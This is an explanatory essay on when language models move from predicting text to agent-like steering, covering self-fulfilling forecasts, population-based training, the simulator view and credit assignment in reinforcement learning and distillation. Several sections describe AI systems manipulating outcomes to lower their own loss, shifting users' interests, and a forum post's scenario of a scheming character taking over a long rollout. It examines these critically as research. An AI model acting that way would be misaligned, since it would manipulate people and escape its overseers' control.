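Cryptographic hashes illustrate the difference between predicting text and planning it. A hash is a code that anyone can quickly compute from a text but nobody can practically work backwards from. Suppose some documents give the hash of a sentence and then the sentence itself. A system that planned its output could choose a sentence, compute its hash and write both. Pretraining discourages this because the sentence in each document is already fixed but isn't available to the model when it predicts the hash. If the model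 committed to a sentence of its own, it would give a high probability to the wrong hash. It gets the lowest loss by treating every character of the hash as equally likely. When such a model generates text, it writes a random hash followed by an unrelated sentence.

A model can still write text that looks planned, and pre-caching probably helps. People who write couplets often have the rhyme in mind before they reach it, so a good predictor of couplets should also work out likely rhymes early. During generation, this preparation can shape the words leading up to the rhyme. The purpose in such text comes from the people who wrote the training data, who chose their words to set up what followed.

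### Predictions that make themselves true

A forecast can change the thing it forecasts. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (Demski, 2019) explores this problem through an informal story about a prediction machine. The worry is that a machine built only to be accurate might learn that it can become more accurate by making the world easier to predict.

But a forecast can also become self-fulfilling without any such pressure. Suppose that drivers who read about a petrol shortage fill up early, so that

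chance of a shortage = 10% + 0.8 × published forecast

If a forecaster announces a 30% chance of a shortage, shortages occur 34% of the time. If the forecaster then announces 34%, shortages rise to 37%. The forecaster only ever matches the latest figures, but further corrections lead towards 50%, where forecast and outcome agree. A 50% rate is the least predictable result possible, with an average loss of 1 bit.

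Unlike the forecaster who keeps correcting the forecast, one rewarded for a low loss, including any reduction achieved through its own influence, is under agent-like pressure. It would do best by announcing either about 4% or about 96%. If it announced 4%, the true chance would be 13%, so the forecast would be badly wrong, but the average loss would be only 0.66 bits.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied which learning methods exploit auto-induced distributional shift, their term for a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. They say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would tend to acquire that behaviour. In pretraining on a fixed dataset, the incentive to change later inputs is absent. It becomes present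 once predictions affect later data, and whether it is revealed then depends on the learning method.

In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. However, if the guess for one is above 0.5, the other is certain to be zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error but removes the other number's entire variance from the next round's error. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this, because each update compared the guess only with the current numbers.

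The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often ended up making the distorted guess. The task and the error measure were the same, but selection between learners could now reward a learner for benefits that arrived a round later.

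Another test shows that a learner scored only on the present can still behave as if it were optimizing for future reward. The learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raised its reward by 0.5 immediately and lowered it by 1 in the next round. A learner that maximizes only the current round's reward should defect, and simple ones did. But Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each move, continued to cooperate 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, with no selection between learners. It usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it was usually receiving the reward for having cooperated before. Its estimates credited the current move with reward that the previous move had earned, the same confusion of correlation with effect as in the two-box game.

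Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training improved its accuracy faster, but also changed users' interests further and shifted the mix of users more quickly. As a remedy, they proposed repeatedly moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had made. This largely worked in the two simple tests but failed in the recommender.

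All these learners were updating their parameters. A language model running in a loop with fixed weights has no updates through which it could learn to make its predictions come true. If it writes a gloomy forecast and then a gloomy story, it has made its forecast come true within the text, but it is no more likely to do so next time.

### Characters and the rule that writes them

Kulveit and colleagues describe a view from AI alignment research that treats a language model as a simulator. On this view, any agency belongs to the characters in the text, not to the network. The view compares the network to a law of physics and the characters to things that obey the law. Gravity acts in the same way on a mountaineer and on a falling stone, regardless of the mountaineer's goal. Likewise, a network can continue a story about a thief with clear goals and still give a high probability to the thief's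 arrest, because such stories often end that way.

Pretraining puts no pressure on a network to behave like an agent, which supports this view. A network that acted on behalf of one character would predict badly whenever that character lost. A better predictor should also be better at predicting foolish characters as well as clever ones.

The view is less reassuring than it may sound, because if a model has access to a bank account, a character who steals money does the same damage as a thief with goals of its own. The comparison also leaves out the difference between a single pass through the network and many passes in a loop, which can keep notes and carry out a plan over thousands of tokens. Even if the network has no goals, the running process may behave as if it does for as long as a single character dominates the text.

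The physics comparison fits chat models less well than purely pretrained ones. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They leave open whether such a model also has sources of agency outside the Assistant. The comparison can't settle this, because post-training may have rewarded outputs for their consequences, which pretraining never does.

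### Is the loop from action to perception already closed?

Kulveit and colleagues prefer a different comparison, to active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a brain tries to reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it senses. It can do this by changing its predictions or by acting on the world. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat.

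According to Kulveit and colleagues, language models already have half of this. Training improves a model's predictions, and the text it produces has effects, since people publish it, carry out its plans and pick up its ideas. Models mostly lack a quick way to perceive those effects. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2023, a new generation of a model appeared about once a year, and its training data contained little about its predecessor's effects.

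Kulveit and colleagues expect developers to close the gap between a model's actions and its perception of their effects, for commercial reasons. Besides training on published text that includes model output, companies can train on users' conversations, and a model might eventually learn continuously from its interactions. They predict that models would then become more agentic and learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody intended this.

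They also predict greater self-awareness. If a person could see only the feeds from dozens of security cameras, knowing their own hair colour would help them find themselves on the screens, but waving a hand would be quicker. Similarly, a model that could see the results of its actions would have a better way to identify itself than recalling descriptions of itself.

Critics reply that the loop is already closed. A model both observes and acts on its context window, and the environment is anyone else who writes there. Suppose a model trained on histories of human tools is writing such a history, and an outside process keeps inserting unlikely words. The model will bring the text back towards something probable. If the insertions are always about bronze, it will end up writing about the Bronze Age, because that topic fits both its predictions and the insertions. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*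 takes a similar position, and also counts the results of a model's tool use as part of the loop.

Most animals act on the world and then observe the result. A language model usually writes its next observation itself, so it can change what it observes without changing the world. It can also get someone else to supply the next words, for example by asking a user a question.

Even so, a closed loop isn't enough to make a model an active inference agent. An agent that acted to reduce surprise would choose the legal notice every time, but a language model that samples from its probabilities chooses it half the time. The return to tool history after a stray word doesn't show that the model has an aim either. In the A/B example, one model went back to A after 99% of its Bs because A was the likely next letter.

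Kulveit and colleagues' prediction therefore depends on later training, and not every kind of training would confirm it. A model repeatedly refitted to data it has influenced is like the petrol forecaster who keeps correcting the forecast, and its text can end up no easier to predict. Steering requires a process that compares outcomes and keeps the outputs that led to better ones, as population-based training did. Developers who release several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best in use might provide such a process without meaning to.

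### Would agents take over a long rollout?

The forum post *A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it for long enough* makes the boldest claim about the fixed-weight loop. It describes a very capable model continuing a text about helpful scientists, with no reinforcement learning and no instruction to behave as an agent. The post argues that some characters, or parts of characters, will be slightly more goal-directed than others and slightly more aware that a machine is generating them. If they influence the next token in a way that gives similar characters more weight later, a form of natural selection begins, and one powerful, hostile agent could end up controlling the text.

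The post compares the characters to people in a room with a microphone. It records one word, usually a loud one, and the model then generates a new set of rooms from the text so far. A person who understood this would speak up. A character could also declare, "Now, and for the next two thousand pages, is my inner monologue", and the model might then write one, since documents that announce a monologue usually contain one.

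The post concedes that this wouldn't happen with an ideal model that samples exactly from its probabilities. A small calculation shows why. Suppose the story so far leaves a 10% chance that the narrator is a schemer and a 90% chance that the narrator is an ordinary person. A schemer's next word is "plan" half the time, and an ordinary narrator's is "plan" 10% of the time. The ideal model gives "plan" a probability of

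0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 14%

If it draws "plan", the chance that the narrator is a schemer rises to 36%. If it draws anything else, the chance falls to 5.8%. The average is

0.14 × 36% + 0.86 × 5.8% ≈ 10%

which is where it started. As the story continues, each rollout settles on one kind of narrator, provided that their words keep differing. About 10% of rollouts settle on a schemer, the same share as in the texts the model learned from.

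Amplification therefore requires a systematic error. If the model gave "plan" a probability of 20%, the average chance of a schemer would rise from 10% to 11.8% after one word. Such an error could change the text completely if repeated thousands of times. Pretraining doesn't penalise this kind of drift, as the post points out.

The calculation gives no reason for the error to favour schemers. The post's simpler example is a model that mentions green objects slightly too often. After reading its own text, the model might predict even more green, because the author seems to like it, or less, because there has been enough already. Common ways of selecting tokens don't favour unusual characters either. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "plan" falls from 14% to 2.6%, and the average chance of a schemer falls from 10% to 6.6%.

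According to the post, agents differ from green objects because they can exploit the process. But the repetition loops described earlier perpetuate themselves without any goals. Suppose a character has a 99.9% chance of surviving each token, and an established loop has a 99.9999% chance. After 10,000 tokens, the character would survive in about 1 in 22,000 rollouts and the loop in 99% of rollouts, so selection for persistence alone would favour the loop.

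A clever enough character might improve its odds, and the post assumes that the text's quality holds up. Larger models also get stuck on repeated statements less often, so the text may not always end in repetition. But the long conversations between copies of a model described earlier mostly settled into thanks, emoji, commentary on the exchange or the model's usual opinions. These patterns persist, but they aren't obviously directed at any goal.

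The post explicitly offers an intuition rather than measurements. One commenter had tried a prompt that told a model to repeatedly reprint the prompt, improve its plans and store its findings, but it produced no big improvement. That is weak evidence against the post, because the prompt asked for an agent and the post is about agents that emerge unintentionally. Another commenter found the idea plausible but mostly irrelevant, because they expected people to deliberately build dangerous agents out of language models long before one emerged by accident.

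A better test would sample very long rollouts from a purely pretrained model at temperature 1 and measure how much of the text describes or carries out the pursuit of a goal. If that share grew more with length than it does in human documents, the argument would have some support. Running the same test at several temperatures would help show whether the growth came from the model's errors or from how tokens were selected.

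### When something answers back

When only the model adds text, the only new input is the randomness in its sampling. The text can get longer and the reasoning can improve, but no information about the world comes in after the prompt. For example, if a character in the text tries to open a door, the model's output also determines whether it opens.

Users and tools change this. Suppose a model has to find a working command for an unfamiliar program, and each command it writes has an independent 10% chance of working. If it writes 20 commands without running any, it can't tell which are good, so the one it picks will work 10% of the time. If it runs each command as it goes and stops at the first success, it will find a working one within 20 tries 88% of the time. The weights and the quality of each guess are the same in both cases.

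This process passes the test for agent-like pressure. If one command works and another fails, the model ends up using the one that works, and if the program's responses were swapped, it would end up using the other. The pressure comes from the error messages and a habit of trying again, which the model could have learned from records of people retrying after errors. This is a modest form of agency, since a thermostat would pass the test too. It is also fallible, like the slot-machine imitator that grew more confident with every loss.

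People using a model can also apply selection pressure. Someone who asks for five answers and continues from the best one has selected it for its expected effects, and only that answer is carried into the next prefix. A program that restarts an agent until its work passes a check selects in a similar way.

Selection for persistence does little to favour agents when a model generates text alone, but it can be strong when users decide whether a conversation continues. Suppose that in half of a chatbot's conversations, it plays a character who ends every reply with an interesting question, and 90% of users respond to each reply. In the other half, only 50% respond. After five replies, 59% of the first group's conversations are still going, compared with 3% of the second's, so 95% of the remaining conversations feature the character who asks questions. This happens without any preference for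 long conversations in the model, and its next conversation starts from the same weights as before unless its developers train it on the remaining conversations.

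## What changes when a model is trained on its own outputs?

Suppose the chatbot's developers now train it on the conversations that lasted five replies. The character who asks questions appears in 95% of them, so a model that learns to predict them will play that character 95% of the time instead of 50%. A second round raises this to 99.7%. The developers cause this shift just by training on the conversations they had, without ever asking for longer ones.

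Training on a model's own outputs can add two things to pretraining. The first is practice on prefixes that the model produced. The second is credit, which means making an early token more likely because of what came later. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) makes a similar distinction between how reinforcement learning optimises for the end goal and how it generates new data to learn from. Training often adds both practice and credit, but only credit creates pressure towards agent-like behaviour.

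### Where practice and credit enter the formula

In pretraining, each text moves the weights in the direction

Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where ∇, the gradient, is the direction that raises a quantity fastest. Reinforcement learning instead samples texts from the model and gives each a reward R. The average reward is the sum of p(x) × R(x) over all possible texts x. Only p depends on the weights, and ∇p equals p × ∇ log p, so the gradient of the average reward is

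average over rollouts of R × Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This is the policy gradient. Unlike the pretraining update, it averages over the model's own rollouts, so the model trains on text it generated. It also multiplies the term for every token, including the first, by R, so each token gets credit for the whole rollout's reward.

If every rollout gets a reward of 1, the average update is exactly zero because the probabilities always sum to one, so training on unselected rollouts doesn't push the model in any direction on average. If successes get 1 and failures get 0, the formula is the ordinary next-token update applied only to the successes. The chatbot's developers were therefore doing a simple kind of reinforcement learning, even though their training code may have looked like pretraining.

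### The same credit for every token

A popular method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several rollouts from one prompt and subtracts their average reward from each reward. In the earlier example of a choice between a legal notice and a reader's letter, suppose four of eight rollouts begin with the notice and three of those succeed. The other four begin with the letter and one succeeds. If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average is ½, so each token gets a weight of +½ in a successful rollout and −½ in a failed one.

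The word that starts the notice gets a total of 3 × ½ − ½ = +1, and the word that starts the letter gets −1. A comma that appears in all eight gets zero. If the letters had succeeded and the notices had failed, the signs would be reversed even with the same prompt and first word, so this passes the test for agent-like pressure.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call giving every token in a rollout the same weight a failure of credit assignment, because a decisive step gets no more credit than a filler word. The resulting training signal is noisy but not wrong on average. With few rollouts, a harmless phrase that happens to appear mostly in the successful ones will become more likely. If all the rollouts for a prompt succeed or all of them fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that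 prompt.

Some methods assign credit more precisely. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), the older method PPO trains a second network to estimate credit for each token. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restarts an agent from just before and just after a stretch of its work and compares how often it succeeds from each point. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time when restarted just before a command and 60% when restarted just after it, the command's credit is 0.3.

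When an agent is trained to use tools, the loss excludes the text the tools return, so the model doesn't learn to write that text itself. But the command that produced a useful result still gets credit for the success that followed, so the model learns to affect its later input.

### Practice without credit

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation) and tested it on a racing game, handwriting recognition and Super Mario Bros. In the racing game, an expert drives first and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner trains on the new and earlier data together, and the cycle repeats.

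The learner now gets practice at recovering from its own mistakes. If it disagrees with the expert at a rate ε in the states it reaches itself, its extra cost over T steps is at most

u × T × ε

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the limit is 0.5, compared with 10 under the worst-case bound for behaviour cloning. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears.

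DAgger doesn't score an action by its later results. Suppose the learner drifts at step 10 and hits a wall at step 15. Its loss at step 10 depends only on whether it agreed with the expert there, so the crash doesn't affect that loss. The expert may well have looked ahead, for example by braking before a bend, but the learner acquires that foresight only by copying the expert.

DAgger's last step is a small exception. After training a series of learners, DAgger keeps the one with the lowest validation error, measured on the states that each learner reaches itself. A learner that happened to steer towards easy stretches of road would have an advantage. Population-based training produced similar agent-like pressure in Krueger and colleagues' tests, but in DAgger it acts only on a short list of candidates. Ross and colleagues note that their guarantee also holds for a learner that picks one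 of the candidates at random, so the selection isn't essential.

A small change to the labels makes them account for an action's later consequences. In AggreVaTe, from *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014), the learner tries an action, the expert takes over, and the label is the total cost from then on. If the learner drifts toward a wall, the label includes the cost of hitting it, unless the expert can avoid the wall. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) shows that DAgger is the special case in which the only cost is disagreement with the expert, so the expert's own future cost is zero.

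### A teacher that grades each token

When the learner is a language model, a stronger model can take the expert's place. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), a student model writes a response, and a teacher model computes next-token probabilities after each prefix of that response. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. On translation, arithmetic and summarisation, students of 77 to 800 million parameters improved over the starting model by 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as they did with standard distillation.

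The student's choice of token also determines which prefixes come next, but Agarwal and colleagues deliberately ignore this effect when they compute the gradient, treating the finished rollout as fixed. The student therefore can't lower its loss by steering towards prefixes where it already agrees with the teacher. Losses at later positions can still improve the internal results the network stores at earlier positions, as in pretraining.

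The version from Thinking Machines looks more like reinforcement learning, since it gives each token a reward:

rₜ = log [teacher(xₜ) / student(xₜ)]

However, it sets the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count, to zero, so each token gets credit only for its own rₜ. In one example, the student is asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan and treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalises the words that begin this approach because it would not have written them. It does not penalise the wrong answer at the end, which follows predictably from the text before it. Because the discount factor is zero, the wrong answer adds nothing to the penalty on the early words.

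On-policy distillation can be very effective. Thinking Machines used it to raise an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on the 2024 AIME from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. Its report also cites the Qwen team's results, in which on-policy distillation reached 74.4%, compared with 67.6% for reinforcement learning, in a tenth of the computing time. These results don't show that credit assignment is unnecessary, because reinforcement learning had already shaped Qwen3's thinking mode. A student can inherit from its teacher a tendency to steer its own later output, even though distillation itself adds no pressure to do so.

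### Adding up the later scores

Other forms of distillation do give a token credit for the tokens that follow it. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) weights each token by the sum of its own score and all later ones, rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T, which measures how closely the text from that token onward agrees with the teacher.

Suppose the teacher gives the notice and the letter 50% each. The student can reproduce the notice perfectly, but its letters differ from the teacher's by 2 nats on average. If each token counts alone, the student learns to choose the notice 50% of the time. If later scores count too, its best choice satisfies

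q / (1 − q) = e² ≈ 7.4

so it writes the notice 88% of the time. If the letter became easy and the notice hard, it would switch. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves the general result for a student that learns from several teachers: the best probability for a token depends on the scores of all its possible continuations. With a single teacher, the pressure disappears once the student can match it everywhere, because no later score is then worth avoiding.

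Gu and colleagues saw this pressure in practice when their student model learned to give empty responses. The scores are negative on average, so a longer response usually has a lower total. Small students also repeated phrases, which the teacher gave high probabilities. In both cases, training favoured outputs that avoided low scores later. The researchers countered this by dividing the later scores by the remaining length and letting the teacher influence the sampling.

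*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current systems avoid the problem by counting only each token's immediate score, which keeps training more stable. The worst-case variance of the training signal grows with the square of the output's length when each token is judged only by its own score, and with the fourth power when all later scores count too.

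Ignoring later scores doesn't prevent bad text, though. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a repetition loop while the teacher assigns high probability to each repeated token, because the earlier repetitions make another one likely. Token-by-token training may therefore fail to penalise a loop, but it doesn't reward the student for entering one.

| Training method | Whose prefixes? | Credit for later tokens? |
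|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Other people's | No |
| DAgger | The learner's | No, except in the final selection |
| AggreVaTe | Mostly the learner's | Yes, assuming the expert takes over |
| Distillation with immediate scores | The student's | No |
| Distillation with summed scores | The student's | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on final results | The model's | Yes |

### Imitating the winners of a card game

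The missing combination is credit without practice, where a model learns from other people's successes. Douglas and colleagues use a card game to show how this can go wrong. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. A player who starts with a heart has a 50% chance of winning, whatever they choose next. A player who starts with a diamond always wins if they choose diamonds in the next two rounds, and always loses otherwise.

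Now train a model on players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, and those who start with a heart win half the time. The share of winners who started with a diamond is

(½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓

A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though a diamond is the better choice. If it started with a diamond, it would always complete the plan by choosing two more, because all the winners who started with a diamond did so.

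Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model chooses an action as if the average agent in the training data will choose its later actions. As in the prize-or-frog problem, a larger model or more records wouldn't help, but here the model mispredicts its own future behaviour rather than a hidden fact about the world.

### Imitating its own wins

The remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it wins, train on those and repeat. The figures for the card game are:

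| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model trained on their wins | 33% | 67% |
| After one round on its own wins | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |
| After ten rounds | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The model always follows a diamond with two more diamonds, so in its own games, starting with a diamond wins twice as often as starting with a heart. Each round of training therefore doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond.

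For the general case, let π(a | s) be the probability that a policy takes action a in state s, and let G(π) be the policy that imitates π's successes. Incoherence is then

κ(π) = Σ D(G(π) ‖ π)

where the sum runs over all states and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. It is zero when imitating its own successes would leave the policy unchanged.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying G leads to an optimal policy, meaning one with the highest possible chance of reward, and that incoherence goes to zero. With only one decision to make, the reason is simple. If s(a) is the chance that action a succeeds, its probability after k rounds is proportional to

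π₀(a) × s(a)ᵏ

where π₀ is the starting policy. An action that succeeds 60% of the time starts level with one that succeeds 50% of the time, but after ten rounds it is about six times as likely. For longer tasks, the proof works backwards from the last decision. Once the later decisions are good, an early action gets credit for what the improved policy can do with it.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, a fixed number of steps, and an all-or-nothing reward given only at the end. The model must see the full state and give every action some probability at the start. Each round must also be exact, as if the model trained without error on unlimited rollouts, which is a demanding assumption. If the best plan needs ten correct choices in a row from ten options each, a random player finds it about once in ten billion attempts. A million rollouts would probably not include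 it, so training would instead reinforce whatever easier plan had worked.

### A padlock and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues also trained small transformers on two games. In the first, a player flips switches to open a padlock with a 15-bit code. Ten bits are always the same and five change from game to game. The training data comes from experts who know the whole code, but the model isn't given it. This produces an auto-suggestive delusion, in which the model flips the last switches itself and then wrongly predicts that the lock will open.

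The researchers then trained the model on its own attempts, labelled as successes or failures. Delusion, measured as the divergence between the model's predicted chances of success and the true chances, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 16.3% to 17.1%. A third model, trained on random attempts without expert data, opened only 0.05% of the locks.

The low accuracy is expected, because flipping the last five switches one after another tries at most 6 of the 32 combinations, which would open the lock about 19% of the time. The retrained model had learned that this often fails, but it hadn't become much better at finding the code. Correcting the delusion takes only practice with real feedback. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in the simplest case, one round of retraining on the model's own actions and their results is enough, even without favouring the successes.

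In the second game, a 2.7-million-parameter model learned from all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, each with a label for the result. The researchers asked it for winning games by putting the label for a win in the prefix, had it play against random opponents, and trained it on 10,000 of these games. They did this twice. A win scores 1 and a draw ½:

| | Score, playing first | Score, playing second | Incoherence, first | Incoherence, second |
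|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The model improved as predicted, although almost all the gain came in the first round. Incoherence did not fall steadily, and for the first player it ended higher than it began. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit. Even in the card game, the divergence at the first card rises slightly, from 0.057 to 0.059, before it shrinks. But the experiment is much stronger evidence that retraining improves play than that it makes a model coherent.

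The first player's score without the win label also rose, from 0.57 to 0.77. The model had started to play to win by default, not only when given the label. The second player's score without the label fell slightly, from 0.33 to 0.32, probably because the model always went first in the retraining games.

These models are tiny and play games with clear rules and rewards, and Douglas and colleagues leave tests on full-scale language models to future work. They also suggest that developers could deliberately keep both faults to limit what a powerful model can do. A model whose predictions assume that an average person will carry out its plans will tend to avoid long ones, and training on successful rollouts removes that tendency.

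### Predicting text less well, and itself better

Evidence from real language models is less direct. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared pretrained Llama 2 and OLMo models with versions tuned on human feedback. The tuned models were worse at predicting text in all nine collections tested, including conversations with chat assistants. They were still worse after both versions had further training on the same collections.

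On their own text, however, the tuned models gave their most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the pretrained models stayed well below 0.7 on both human text and their own. A simple classifier could also predict the next few tokens from a model's activations more accurately for tuned models than for pretrained ones.

Li and colleagues then sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in about 60% of the tuned models' responses. The repeated passages, which they call anchor spans, tended to come in the same order, with more varied text between them. The pretrained model's responses had no such structure, even when they adjusted its sampling so that both models' text was similarly varied overall.

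One interpretation is that the anchor spans act as an implicit blueprint. A model that can predict it will return to certain passages can plan around them, but it can't plan if its later choices are close to random. If so, tuning has reduced predictor-policy incoherence, because the models' predictions of their later text match what they go on to write.

Anchor spans may also be common because human raters like a standard introduction and a tidy conclusion. Training would then make both common whether or not they help the model write the rest. More predictable text also makes classification easier, even if the model isn't planning. To separate these explanations, researchers could remove an anchor span from a response and check whether the model's later text gets worse. The models are also old, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of rewards from that of the example answers developers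 usually train on first.

### Does tuning teach models to plan?

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) looked for planning in Gemma-2-2B by finding internal features that represent a later token and testing whether suppressing them changes the output. On 13 tasks where the instruction-tuned version planned, it solved all 13, while the pretrained version solved seven (54%). But the pretrained version often planned too. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the right solution.

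In that case, tuning mainly helped the model choose between plans it could already make. This fits the earlier finding that pretraining rewards preparation for later tokens. However, the comparison favours the tuned model because the researchers selected tasks on which it had planned. Also, 13 tasks are too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) studies a newer model and comes closer to the question of whether training makes models shape their later input. It uses reinforcement learning to train a model to predict how a computer environment would respond to commands. The model's accuracy on records from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make a model a worse predictor, despite what Li and colleagues' results might suggest; the effect depends on what the reward is for.

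The trained model also used its predictions to choose actions. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages to an unknown recipient. The model correctly predicted that changing the delivery route would not help, because the server checks the recipient first, so it changed the recipient settings instead. Before this training, the model had made the wrong prediction about the same error. The reward for accurate predictions didn't itself favour changing the environment, but a model that can predict what a command will do can use that prediction to decide whether to run it.
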